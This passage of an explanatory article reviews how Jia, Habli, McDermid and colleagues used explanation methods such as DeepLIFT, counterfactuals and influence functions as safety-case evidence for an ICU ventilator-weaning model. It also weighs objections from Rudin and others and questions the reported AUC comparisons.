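# Yan Jia, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues on explanations as safety evidence for machine learning in healthcare

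## Safety cases, opaque models and explanation methods

Explanation methods, often called explainable AI (XAI), give people an understandable account of a machine-learning model or one of its predictions. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, argued that these methods can supply evidence for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. They tried the idea on a model that predicts when intensive-care patients can come off a ventilator, and concluded that explanations help but cannot assure safety on their own.

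Yan Jia, John McDermid and Ibrahim Habli worked as safety engineers at the University of York. Jia was a research fellow, McDermid was a professor who had studied the safety of complex systems for over thirty years, and Habli was a reader in safety-critical systems. The fourth author, Tom Lawton, is a consultant in critical care and anaesthesia in Bradford and a former computer programmer. Their paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Emerging Topics in Computing*, although the cover sheet on the copy in the White Rose repository gives a different IEEE journal.

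### How engineers argue that a device is safe

In safety engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a system behaves as intended, and safely, in the place where people use it. Engineers start from hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm if nobody controls them. Jia's doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), uses the example of an infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate. Delivering the drug at the wrong rate is a hazard. An engineer first considers the consequences, such as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that some drugs could cause if they flow too fast. The engineer then works backwards to possible causes, such as a mistyped rate or a motor that runs too fast, and forwards from small faults, such as a blocked line, to see which hazards they could produce.

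Engineers usually estimate the risk of each hazard by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. If the risk is too high, they write derived safety requirements to make the hazard less likely or limit the damage if it happens. For the pump, one requirement might be that it must reject any rate above a stated maximum for the drug.

Engineers then verify and validate the pump. Verification means showing that the pump meets its written requirements, for instance by entering an excessive rate and seeing whether the pump refuses it. Validation means showing that the requirements are right for the intended use. A maximum rate that suits adults could be dangerous on a children's ward, so a pump can pass every verification test and still fail validation.

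The safety case combines all this for whoever decides on deployment. It consists of an argument, the evidence for it, and a statement of the context in which the argument holds. Some regulators ask for one before they approve a device, and Jia cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on infusion pumps as an example.

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the 1990s (Burr and Leslie, 2021, *Ethical Assurance*). Rectangles hold the claims, which GSN calls goals. The top goal might be that the pump is acceptably safe on an adult ward, and it breaks down into smaller goals, perhaps one per hazard, until a test report or analysis can support each one directly. Circles hold references to that evidence, which GSN calls solutions. Other shapes record the context and the strategy for splitting a goal,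 and a small diamond marks any unfinished branch.

Similar systems tend to need similar arguments, so engineers also write patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks for the details of each system. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument where it does not apply can be dangerous.

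### Where machine learning does not fit

The established standards assume that development runs from requirements through design and code to testing, so that each test checks a requirement. Machine learning developers instead gather data, choose an algorithm, train a model and test it, repeating these steps until they are satisfied with the results.

Machine learning systems lack a full specification because people tend to use machine learning where they cannot write down the rules. A representative set of data takes the place of the detailed specification, and the requirements that remain are mostly about results. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give the example of a system that screens X-ray images for cancer. Its safety requirements would probably set acceptable rates of true and false positives,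 taking account of how well human experts do and how closely a clinician checks the output.

Testers can verify a requirement like that, but meeting it doesn't show whether the model gets its results for reasons that will hold in another hospital. Hawkins and colleagues mention that models predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which differ between hospitals and shift with the demand for beds.

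An engineer can review the pump's code line by line, but a trained neural network is a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read in the same way. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, add that inspection might not help even if it were feasible, because the model's structure may not match the features a person would use. Some image classifiers, for example, change their answer when somebody adds noise too faint for a human to notice. This is a problem for safety work because analysts tracing a hazard back to its causes cannot continue the search inside the model.

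Without a specification, developers often use human performance as the standard to beat. Jia and colleagues object that human performance varies between clinicians, and for the same clinician over time. It also depends on the patient, particularly when the patient has several illnesses, and doctors may disagree about the best treatment.

Jia and colleagues propose using explanations for what they describe as direct validation of the model as a whole, when nobody can state in full what a correct model would do. Clinicians look at what drives the model's predictions and judge whether those factors make medical sense. This relies heavily on the explanation being accurate and on the clinician being able to judge it, and most of the later dispute is about one or the other.

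### The explanation methods

Take a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will be ready to go home tomorrow.

People can read an interpretable model directly. Examples are small decision trees and logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Jia and colleagues note that even these models become hard to follow when they have very many inputs or inputs of very different kinds, and medical data often have both.

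More complex models, neural networks among them, need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. Three sorts matter here.

- Feature importance gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Some methods change or remove an input and record how far the prediction moves. Others calculate how steeply the output changes as each input changes. SHAP, a popular method, treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game and divides the prediction among them as if it were the winnings; exact shares take too long to compute for large models, so it approximates them. DeepLIFT, the method in the ventilator study, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input that the user chooses, and traces the difference back to the inputs.
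- A counterfactual example is an altered version of an input for which the model gives a different prediction. For a patient whom the model would keep in hospital, it might show that a slightly higher blood-oxygen reading would have tipped the prediction to discharge. A good one stays close to the real patient, changes few things, and changes them to values that are possible. Nobody can act on advice to be ten years younger.
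- Influential instances are the training records that most affected what the model learned, or how it treats a given case. The plain way to find them is to delete a record, retrain the model and see what changes. With a large dataset that is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect mathematically. If the model wrongly sends a patient home, its influential instances may include records with mistaken labels.

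Explanations can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. Counterfactual examples are local. Feature importance scores are local when calculated for one patient and global when averaged over a whole dataset. Roughly speaking, a regulator deciding whether to approve a model wants global explanations, while a doctor making a decision about one patient wants local ones.

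### Where the idea came from

The York group had been working towards the 2022 argument for about two years. In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ward and Habli (2020) wrote a GSN pattern whose top claim, as Burr and Leslie report it, is "The {ML Model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}". Interpretability in this pattern depends on the context, which covers the time, setting and audience. A team using the pattern must first work out why its project needs interpretability.

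*Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance for York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, shows that the need for explanation varies a lot between projects. One project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another can tolerate no accidents, so people need to predict the model's behaviour in advance. Ward divides the planning into what to explain, when, and to whom. The "what" may be a single decision, the logic of the whole model, the learning algorithm, or how the model's internal parameters relate to concepts people understand. Developers mostly need global explanations, to find and correct weaknesses, while end users need local ones.

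Burr and Leslie, who work on the ethics of data-driven technology at the Alan Turing Institute, liked the pattern but thought it was narrow. It justifies interpretability by the need to show that a system is safe to operate, which is separate from other reasons for wanting an explanation, such as informed consent or respect for a patient's autonomy. They acknowledge that the opening question about why a project needs interpretability leaves room for those reasons.

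AMLAS followed in February 2021, with Jia and Habli among its authors. It divides the assurance of a machine-learning component into six stages: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and has its own GSN pattern, and the completed patterns together form the component's safety case. Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint", possibly crucial to whether people accept a system, and admit it as a safety requirement only where developers can link it clearly to a safety outcome. The 2022 paper is largely an attempt to supply that link. In it, Jia and colleagues found that AMLAS and the FDA's proposals set good high-level objectives but did not give enough detail on how to meet them.

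People have since used AMLAS in hospitals, and the English National Health Service has issued supplementary guidance on it for healthcare. Paterson and colleagues describe how Festor and others applied it to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The difficult part came at the start, when clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what would count as unsafe treatment and how the model's output could contribute to it. Paterson and colleagues still list how to measure safety requirements for machine learning precisely as an open question.

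Jia's thesis, from August 2021, also includes a sepsis case, which shows how much the older methods can do when a hazard is easy to state. The model recommends vasopressor doses, and the hazard is a sudden change of dose. Jia distinguished between the model recommending a sudden change and a patient receiving one, because a doctor decides the final dose and a nurse gives it, and either might catch the error. Jia then used the safety analysis to change the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, and compared the largest jump between consecutive doses under the clinicians, the original model and the modified one.

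A jump in dose can be measured, so engineers can write a requirement about it and test for it. In the ventilator study, another chapter of the same thesis, the safety requirement is that the prediction of a patient's readiness to come off the machine be "timely". That is much harder to turn into a test, and explanations are more useful here.

The last step before the 2022 paper was an article in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* by McDermid, Jia, Zoe Porter and Habli. They thought it unlikely that assurance for machine learning would ever become as rigorous as it is for conventional software, and expected that explanations might therefore take on a larger role in time. But they also cautioned that explanation methods describe, often approximately, how a model arrives at its predictions, and that such a description is not a justification.

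Suppose feature importance shows that the discharge model relies heavily on a patient's age. A developer can explain that this weighting gave accurate results in training, but both statements only describe the model. Whether it *should* rely on age depends on whether the training data were suitable, whether accuracy on those data was the right aim, and whether the pattern makes clinical sense for the patients it will be used for. People made those choices, and McDermid and colleagues hold that people must give the reasons for them. They also warn that an explanation that looks more rigorous or complete than it is will encourage unwarranted trust in the model.

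## What explanations can show before a model is deployed

Jia and colleagues treat explainability as one of six things that affect the safety of a machine-learning system. They draw the six as the corners of a hexagon, which they call a spider diagram:

- Performance, which developers can measure with accuracy or with AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC shows how well a model separates two classes; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
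- Data management. A model trained on biased data may learn the bias or even amplify it.
- The human-machine interface, since some designs make operator errors more likely.
- Robustness, meaning that predictions stay stable when the inputs vary slightly.
- Explainability, from either an interpretable model or post-hoc explanations.
- Other safety controls for the particular task. In an online triage service, for example, certain words should trigger an emergency response instead of another question.

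The area inside the hexagon gives a rough impression of how safe the system is, but nobody can calculate it yet. Performance has standard measures and robustness has some candidate measures, but researchers have not agreed on how to score explanations, and the "other controls" corner is even harder to score. Jia and colleagues also say the six corners are not a complete list.

They use the diagram to argue that an opaque model could be safer than an interpretable one if it makes fewer mistakes, because performance also affects safety. They think people who call deep neural networks simply unsafe are really objecting to their opacity, and treating that as enough to decide whether the networks are safe. If an interpretable model performs about as well, developers should choose it. Otherwise, they have to trade performance against interpretability, record their reasons in the safety case, and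 use post-hoc explanations to partly make up for any lost interpretability.

### The ventilator model

The running example comes from *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021). About 40% of intensive-care patients need a ventilator that works through a tube in the windpipe. Removing the tube is called extubation. Patients who keep the tube too long risk pneumonia, airway injury and delirium. If doctors remove it too early, they may have to put it back, sometimes urgently, and the patient is more likely to die. Hospitals use different criteria for deciding when to extubate, and there is no agreed standard protocol.

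Every hour, the model predicts whether a patient will be ready for extubation in the next hour. It uses 25 features, including age, heart rate, blood gases, level of sedation and the ventilator's settings. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue.

The data came from MIMIC-III, a free database of patient records from a Boston hospital. The team began with 8,860 admissions and removed children and anyone who died in hospital, which left 7,328. They then excluded 4,643 more because at least one of the 25 features was missing or plainly wrong. Further exclusions left 2,299 admissions, with 1,839 used for training, 229 for tuning the model and 231 for the final test.

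Jia, Habli and colleagues chose a convolutional neural network because it had a higher AUC than the interpretable models they tried. Because of that choice, the rest of the safety argument needs post-hoc explanations.

### Using explanations to check the training

Jia and colleagues think that explaining the data can matter at least as much as explaining the model. Explanation methods are of little use at the data stage, except for prototypes, which are typical records that help people understand a large dataset. Developers should be able to show that their data follow the right formats, have no important gaps, are correct, are relevant to the clinical problem and are reasonably balanced. Balance might mean including enough women if the model is meant for both sexes.

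Explanations can help developers debug a model during training. Developers can generate adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that make the model go wrong, and add them to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Such examples are hard to produce for tables of patient measurements, so the ventilator study used influential instances instead.

The team wanted to know whether to train the model on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning they needed the tube back within 48 hours. Some of these patients may have come off the ventilator too soon, and a model trained on them might learn to recommend the same mistake.

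Jia and colleagues trained one network with the patients whose extubations had failed and one without them. Accuracy differed too slightly to settle the question. They then picked a random test case on which the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed extubations correctly predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator, while the network trained with them predicted that the patient was ready to come off.

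To find out which training records had pushed the prediction the wrong way, they used influence functions. The idea is to ask what would happen to the error on this test patient if one training record counted very slightly more. Giving a record more weight shifts the model's parameters a little, and the shift makes the error on the test patient larger or smaller. Influence functions estimate that change without retraining the model:

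I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training record, z_test is the test patient, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the training record changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian matrix, describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. Multiplying ∇L(z) by −H⁻¹ gives the shift in the parameters when the record is given more weight. Multiplying that shift by ∇L(z_test)ᵀ gives the change in the test patient's loss. A negative result means that giving the record more weight would reduce the model's error for this patient, and a positive result means that it would increase the error.

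Three of the 15 most harmful training records came from patients with failed extubations. Among the most influential records from the failed-extubation group, more were harmful than helpful. The team therefore left out the whole group and chose the network trained without it for validation.

In the 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues had already excluded 249 patients with failed extubations because removing the tube too early might have caused the failures, which would make those patients' weaning schedules misleading. The influence analysis supports that decision with some evidence that these records can mislead the model, although the evidence comes from a single test patient.

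The method could be more useful when nobody suspects a problem in advance. Developers can start from any wrong prediction, rank the training records by their influence on it, and look for what the harmful ones have in common. They might find wrong labels, or a group of patients who are poorly represented in the data. This lets experts recheck only the most influential records when a dataset is too large to recheck in full.

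### What regulators ask for

For validation, Jia and colleagues wanted objectives that regulators would recognise. They combined a 2019 FDA proposal with principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The forum's principles, published in the US as the FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), pose three questions about medical software:

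- Is there a valid clinical association between the software's output and the condition it targets?
- Does the software process its inputs correctly, so that its output is accurate, reliable and precise? This is analytical validation.
- Does using the output achieve the intended purpose, for the intended patients, in real clinical care? This is clinical validation.

Jia and colleagues rearranged these into performance, analytical validation and clinical validation. They see no role for explanations in analytical validation, which checks that developers built the software correctly and that the same inputs always give the same prediction. A feature ranking would reveal little about a coding error, and ordinary safety-critical software engineering already covers these checks with formal specifications, test coverage and automated code analysis.

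Jia, Habli and colleagues use explanations for clinical validation, which they split into clinical association and robustness. Clinical association means that evidence links the model's output to the clinical condition in the intended patients. Robustness here means that the model can distinguish the classes without relying too heavily on any one input.

This aim is narrower than the forum's. The forum defines a clinically meaningful output as one that has a positive effect on health, specified as measurable outcomes that matter to patients. No explanation of a model can show that effect, and Jia and colleagues accept that clinical trials will often be necessary as well.

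The FDA later withdrew the 2017 guidance, on January 7, 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The guidance was never binding, and the objectives remain sensible engineering aims, but developers can no longer cite it as current FDA thinking.

### Clinical association: does the model use sensible factors?

To test clinical association, the team used DeepLIFT to score the 25 features. Their reference input was an artificial patient with the lowest value in the dataset for every feature, and the network's output for this patient was 0.13. A positive score means that a feature pushed the prediction up from that value, towards staying on the ventilator, and a negative score means that it pushed the prediction down, towards extubation.

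One reason for choosing DeepLIFT was that it can handle saturation, where a network's output has levelled off and a small change to an input may make no difference. A method that uses only the local slope would then score that input zero, even if it mattered a great deal. DeepLIFT measures the whole difference from the reference, so it can still give the input a score.

Averaged over the dataset, the five most important features were:

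1. The patient's score on the Richmond scale, which runs from sedated through calm to agitated. Clinicians often sedate ventilated patients, and an alert, calm patient is more likely to be ready.
2. The fraction of oxygen in the air that the ventilator supplies.
3. The ventilator's mode. Some modes do not suit patients who are breathing for themselves, so they cannot easily support weaning.
4. Peak inspiratory pressure, the highest airway pressure as the ventilator pushes air in.
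5. Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure that the ventilator maintains at the end of each breath out.

The two pressures reflect how hard the ventilator has to work. Jia and colleagues compared the ranking with a published checklist of bedside criteria for weaning. Its first item, that the patient is cooperative and free of pain, fits the sedation score. The third covers both the oxygen fraction and PEEP. They relied on clinical reasoning for ventilator mode and peak pressure, and also consulted clinicians about the results. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero, as the researchers had expected.

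Jia, Habli and colleagues also considered extracting rules from the network, of the form "if the oxygen fraction is below a certain level and the patient is alert, then extubate". They preferred feature importance partly because clinicians in earlier research had consistently said they needed to know which features drove a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. Machine learning is also most useful for complex decisions where doctors have no agreed rules, and doctors can agree on which factors matter more easily than on exact rules. Even a rule that is right for every case in a test set may not convince an individual clinician, and waiting for experts to settle on universal rules before approval could delay useful systems for a long time.

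The preference is weaker for images because a highlighted patch of an X-ray may not correspond to anything a doctor would name. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest methods that measure how much a prediction depends on a concept clinicians have already defined.

The best evidence that feature importance adds something to ordinary testing comes from the Royal Society article, in which McDermid and colleagues compared two networks trained for the same ventilator task. The convolutional network was 86.5% accurate, and a deep neural network of a different design was 87.1%. Their AUCs were 0.93 to 0.94, so there was little reason to prefer either on performance alone.

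DeepLIFT gave the patient's alertness a high importance score in both networks. Age and gender were more important in the deep network, while the convolutional network relied more on the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode, which clinicians would normally consider.

McDermid and colleagues argue that a regulator who sees the two rankings can ask why age and gender matter so much in one network and what that might mean for particular groups of patients. The regulator would have had no reason to ask this from the accuracy figures alone. The researchers do not conclude that the convolutional network is less biased, since removing a characteristic such as gender from a model's reasoning rarely removes the risk of bias and can make it worse.

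### Robustness: how much has to change?

The team used counterfactual examples to assess robustness. The more they have to change a patient's data to reverse the prediction, the more robust the model is.

The result depends on how developers measure that distance. They can count the features that changed (the L0 distance), add up the sizes of the changes (L1), take the straight-line distance (L2) or look only at the largest change (L∞). Jia and colleagues favour L2 for an overall robustness score, because earlier work suggested that a model robust under L2 is also robust under the other measures.

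They used a tool called DiCE, which produces several different counterfactuals for each patient and can hold fixed anything that cannot change, such as age. Their example is a 78-year-old woman for whom the model's output was 0.93, a confident prediction that she should stay on the ventilator. DiCE produced three altered versions of her data, each of which brought the output below 0.5. Thirteen of the 25 features stayed the same in all three. The other twelve were:

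| Feature | Actual patient | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 119 | – | 110 | – |
| Respiratory rate | 24 | 26 | – | – |
| Blood oxygen saturation (%) | 98 | – | – | 96 |
| Inspired oxygen fraction | 100% | – | 40% | – |
| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean airway pressure | 14 | – | 10 | – |
| Tidal volume (depth of breath) | 541 | – | – | 560 |
| Spontaneous respiratory rate | 0 | – | 24 | – |
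| Richmond scale | −1 | – | 0 | – |
| Arterial oxygen pressure | 124 | 108 | 118 | – |
| Spontaneous breathing trial | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | CMV/ASSIST/AutoFlow | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV | SIMV/PSV |
| Features changed | | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Model output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

A dash means no change. In every version the patient has a lower PEEP, a different ventilator mode and a successful spontaneous breathing trial, a test in which she breathes for a while with little or no help from the machine. These changes make sense for a patient who is ready for extubation. At least five features had to change each time, which Jia and colleagues take as evidence that the prediction for this patient is robust. They add that one patient cannot show that the whole model is robust, and that a proper robustness score would need many more patients.

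The 2021 paper also used the second version to check DeepLIFT. Jia and colleagues expected the two methods to agree, because changing a feature with a large score should move the prediction more than changing one with a small score would. Ventilator mode, PEEP, oxygen fraction and the Richmond scale all scored highly, and all changed. Arterial oxygen pressure also changed, from 124 to 118, although its score for this patient was only 0.05. When the team restored it to 124, the output moved from 0.168 to 0.169, so the low score was about right.

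Jia and colleagues also suggest that clinicians could use counterfactuals like these at the bedside, but nobody had used the model in practice when they wrote.

### The safety argument

Jia and colleagues put the evidence together in a GSN diagram. The top goal is that the model meets its safety requirement of timely predictions. The argument then follows the stages of development, with one goal for each:

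- The data are suitable: they conform to the right formats and are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant. The authors leave this goal undeveloped.
- The choice of algorithm takes account of the trade-off between performance and explainability. The evidence is the comparison of the network's AUC with those of the other models.
- Training reflects the safety requirement. The influence-function results support the decision to leave out failed extubations. This goal is only partly developed, because the authors would also have to justify other choices, such as the training parameters.
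- Verification and validation show that the model meets the requirement. This goal has several parts:
  - Analytical validation, which they leave undeveloped.
  - Performance, which rests on the same AUC figures.
  - Robustness, which rests on their reasons for choosing DiCE and on the table of counterfactuals. This is partly developed, since the table covers one patient.
  - Clinical association, which rests on their reasons for choosing DeepLIFT and on the feature ranking, backed by the clinical literature and by clinicians' review.

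Explanations supply evidence for training, robustness and clinical association, but only the clinical association goal is complete. The argument also includes the reasons for choosing each explanation method, so a reviewer can challenge the choice of DeepLIFT as well as the ranking it produced. If developers update the model, they have to generate new explanations, because the old ones describe the previous version.

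The undeveloped data goal is a substantial gap. The team dropped 63% of otherwise eligible admissions because of missing or erroneous values, and a full safety case would have to show that the remaining patients represent the people the model is meant for. Two corners of the spider diagram, the human-machine interface and the other safety controls, have no goal of their own. The top goal covers only the model, so a hospital would need a wider argument that includes the screen clinicians see and what happens when the model is wrong.

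Jia and colleagues call the argument partial and say that it is not enough to justify using the model on patients.

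## Objections to relying on explanations

Jia and colleagues use post-hoc explanations to partly compensate for a model's opacity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should instead build interpretable models for decisions that can seriously affect somebody's life. Other critics put less weight on interpretability and want developers to validate a model rigorously before trying to explain it.

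### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin's main argument is that explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and since users cannot tell which cases those are, they cannot trust the explanation or the model.

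Even perfect agreement between an explanation and a model's predictions would not be enough, because the explanation can reproduce those predictions from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

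Explanations can also leave out too much. A heat map shows which part of a picture an image classifier uses, but not how it uses it. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for a flute. When something goes wrong, developers have to troubleshoot both the model and its explanation.

The fidelity argument applies most directly to surrogates, which are simple models that developers train to imitate a complex one. The ventilator study used none. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) include both completeness and soundness in fidelity. An explanation is complete if it contains enough information to work out the model's output, and sound if the information it contains is true. Rudin's argument shows that an explanation simpler than the model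 cannot be complete, but it could still be sound. A counterfactual example gives the model's output for an altered patient, which anyone can confirm by running the model. A DeepLIFT ranking is harder to check, and nobody could calculate a patient's prediction from its 25 average scores.

Rudin also denies that developers usually have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. For structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patient measurements, Rudin finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains when it could read the results, spot errors in the data and process the data again, and its most accurate models were simple ones.

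Rudin admits that interpretable models can take more computation and more expert time. But for high-stakes decisions, that costs less than a flawed model. Rudin suggests two possible rules:

- Nobody may deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well.
- Anyone who introduces an opaque model must at least report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

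The York researchers accept much of this. Jia and colleagues agree that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful, and they would choose an interpretable model if it performed about as well. McDermid and colleagues concede that their table matching explanation methods to users' needs seems to support the view that critical decisions call for interpretable models. They disagree with the critics about how often developers really have to choose between interpretability and performance. They consider interpretable models less powerful than many alternatives, and think a more powerful model may be justified if explanations can still help people investigate incidents afterwards.

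The 2021 review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* contains a similar objection, that many real problems are too complicated for interpretable models. It also cites an argument by Watson and others that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* (2023) objects instead that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. Rudin agrees that no single definition can fit every field, but a regulator would need one to enforce the first rule.

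### Did the ventilator task need a neural network?

The York team followed Rudin's second rule by publishing results for the alternatives. The first three columns below come from the 2021 ventilator paper and the last from the 2022 safety paper. Recall is the share of true cases that a model identifies. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and a support vector machine fits the best boundary between two classes.

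| Model | Accuracy (2021) | Recall (2021) | AUC (2021) | AUC (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 86% | 86% | 0.94 | 0.923 |
| Plain neural network | 85% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.784 |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 84% | 0.83 | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 70% | 61% | 0.61 | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 81% | 74% | 0.74 | 0.808 |
| Random forest | 87% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.748 |

The convolutional network has the highest AUC by a wide margin, but the random forest is one point ahead of it on accuracy, and logistic regression is only four points behind.

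In the 2021 results, the AUC also almost equals the recall for every model except the convolutional network. There is no reason to expect this if Jia and colleagues calculated AUC in the usual way, from the probabilities each model produces. It would happen if they used the models' final yes-or-no answers instead. AUC would then be the average of the share of positive cases the model gets right and the share of negative cases it gets right, which standard software often reports as "recall".

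The F1 scores in the same paper, which combine precision (the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct) and recall, support this reading. By the paper's formula, the random forest's precision of 90% and recall of 77% should give an F1 of 83%, but the paper reports 80%. A gap like this can appear when software averages each measure over both classes.

So the competing models' AUCs were probably calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of predicted probabilities, which usually makes AUC too low. This is an inference from the published figures, but the code is public, so anyone could check it by recalculating the AUCs from the predicted probabilities. If it is right, the comparison was unfair, and the gap between the convolutional network and logistic regression would be closer to the differences in accuracy (86% against 82%) and recall (86% against 84%) than to the reported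 difference in AUC.

The 2022 paper gives no recall figures, so the same check cannot be done on it. Its AUC for logistic regression matches the earlier figure after rounding, which suggests that any error carried over. But the support vector machine's AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.826, so the team must have changed something.

The Royal Society article gives another reason for doubt, because its plain deep network had about the same AUC as the convolutional one. It is hard to see why the plain network in the 2021 paper would have an AUC of 0.76 when it was only two points less accurate. There is also little reason to expect a large advantage from the convolutional design, because convolutions usually help by combining neighbouring values, such as adjacent pixels, and each of this network's convolution layers processes one position at a time.

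This matters for the safety case because the AUC table is the evidence for both the choice of algorithm and the model's performance. If corrected figures showed that logistic regression performed about as well, Jia and colleagues would have to choose it under their own rule, and they would no longer need post-hoc explanations. The comparison also left out some stronger interpretable methods, such as generalised additive models, which Jia and colleagues list as interpretable but did not test. The published evidence therefore does not establish that the task needed an opaque model, although an interpretable model might not have matched the network, and four points of accuracy could matter in intensive care.

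### Validation before explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) raised a different objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They want rigorous validation to come first. According to Jia and colleagues, they argue that current methods only describe what a model does and cannot show whether it *should* do it.

Others share the worry that explanations offer false comfort. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports an argument by Babic and colleagues that after-the-fact explanations give people "ersatz understanding", the feeling that they understand the model better when they have learned little about how it works. Grote, a philosopher at Tübingen, discusses a related position, reliabilism, in *The Allure of Simplicity*. Roughly, reliabilists think that a good enough record of correct results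 can justify using a model nobody understands.

Some evidence from medical imaging supports this pessimism. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study in which researchers compared heat maps with radiologists' judgements on chest X-rays and found that the heat maps were consistently worse at locating disease. But a heat map may miss the disease either because it misdescribes the model or because the model relies on the wrong part of the image, and only the first would be a fault in the explanation.

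Jia and colleagues reply that it is unrealistic to expect explanation methods to "close the loop" by themselves, and that this is a job for clinical judgement. They also see explanations as one kind of evidence among several, not as a substitute for validation. They would supplement code checks and clinical trials with tests that exercise as much of the network as possible and with mathematical proofs of properties such as robustness.

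Explanations can also reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recall a model that learned that asthma patients had a lower risk of complications. These patients did better because hospitals treated them aggressively. A test on more records from the same hospital, or from another that treated asthma patients the same way, would have counted the model's low-risk predictions as correct. A clinician who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have had reason to object.

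Rudin gives a similar example, in which a neural network for chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's anatomy. Rudin says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem.

These examples support using explanations to look for faults. If an explanation shows something strange, developers can investigate it in other ways, and a false alarm does little harm. The ventilator safety case instead uses the feature ranking as evidence that the model relies on sensible factors. If the ranking is wrong, clinicians may approve a model that works in some other way, and they cannot catch the mistake because they see only the ranking. The York reply therefore depends on whether the explanations are accurate.

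Markus and colleagues similarly argue that explanations can help people check whether a model is fair or robust, but cannot guarantee that it is. They also think explanations may not be worthwhile once a model has been shown to work well enough in practice. This supports putting validation first where possible, although they note that medical systems may be hard to test sufficiently before use.

### How far can anyone trust the explanations?

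Jia and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure the quality of explanations. Researchers usually judge a surrogate by how closely it matches the model. For feature importance, researchers have proposed rules that a good method should obey, such as giving the same scores to two networks that always produce the same outputs. For explanations that use examples, researchers often ask people whether the explanation is useful or helps them guess what the model will predict.

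Different evaluations can also favour different methods. Jia and colleagues cite Adebayo and others, who proposed two "sanity checks" for heat maps in 2018. One replaces a trained network's parameters with random values, and the other trains the network on randomly shuffled labels. If the heat map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. Simple gradients and the GradCAM method both passed. In a later study of satellite images that used other measures, GradCAM again scored well, but gradients did not stand out. Neither ventilator paper reports running the sanity checks on DeepLIFT.

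#### The feature ranking

The DeepLIFT scores have a more specific problem because the reference uses the lowest value of every feature. Jia and colleagues scaled each feature from 0 to 1, so every reference value was 0. DeepLIFT's score for a feature is then the patient's scaled value multiplied by a modified slope. If a patient has the lowest value for a feature, that feature's score must be zero, however the network uses it.

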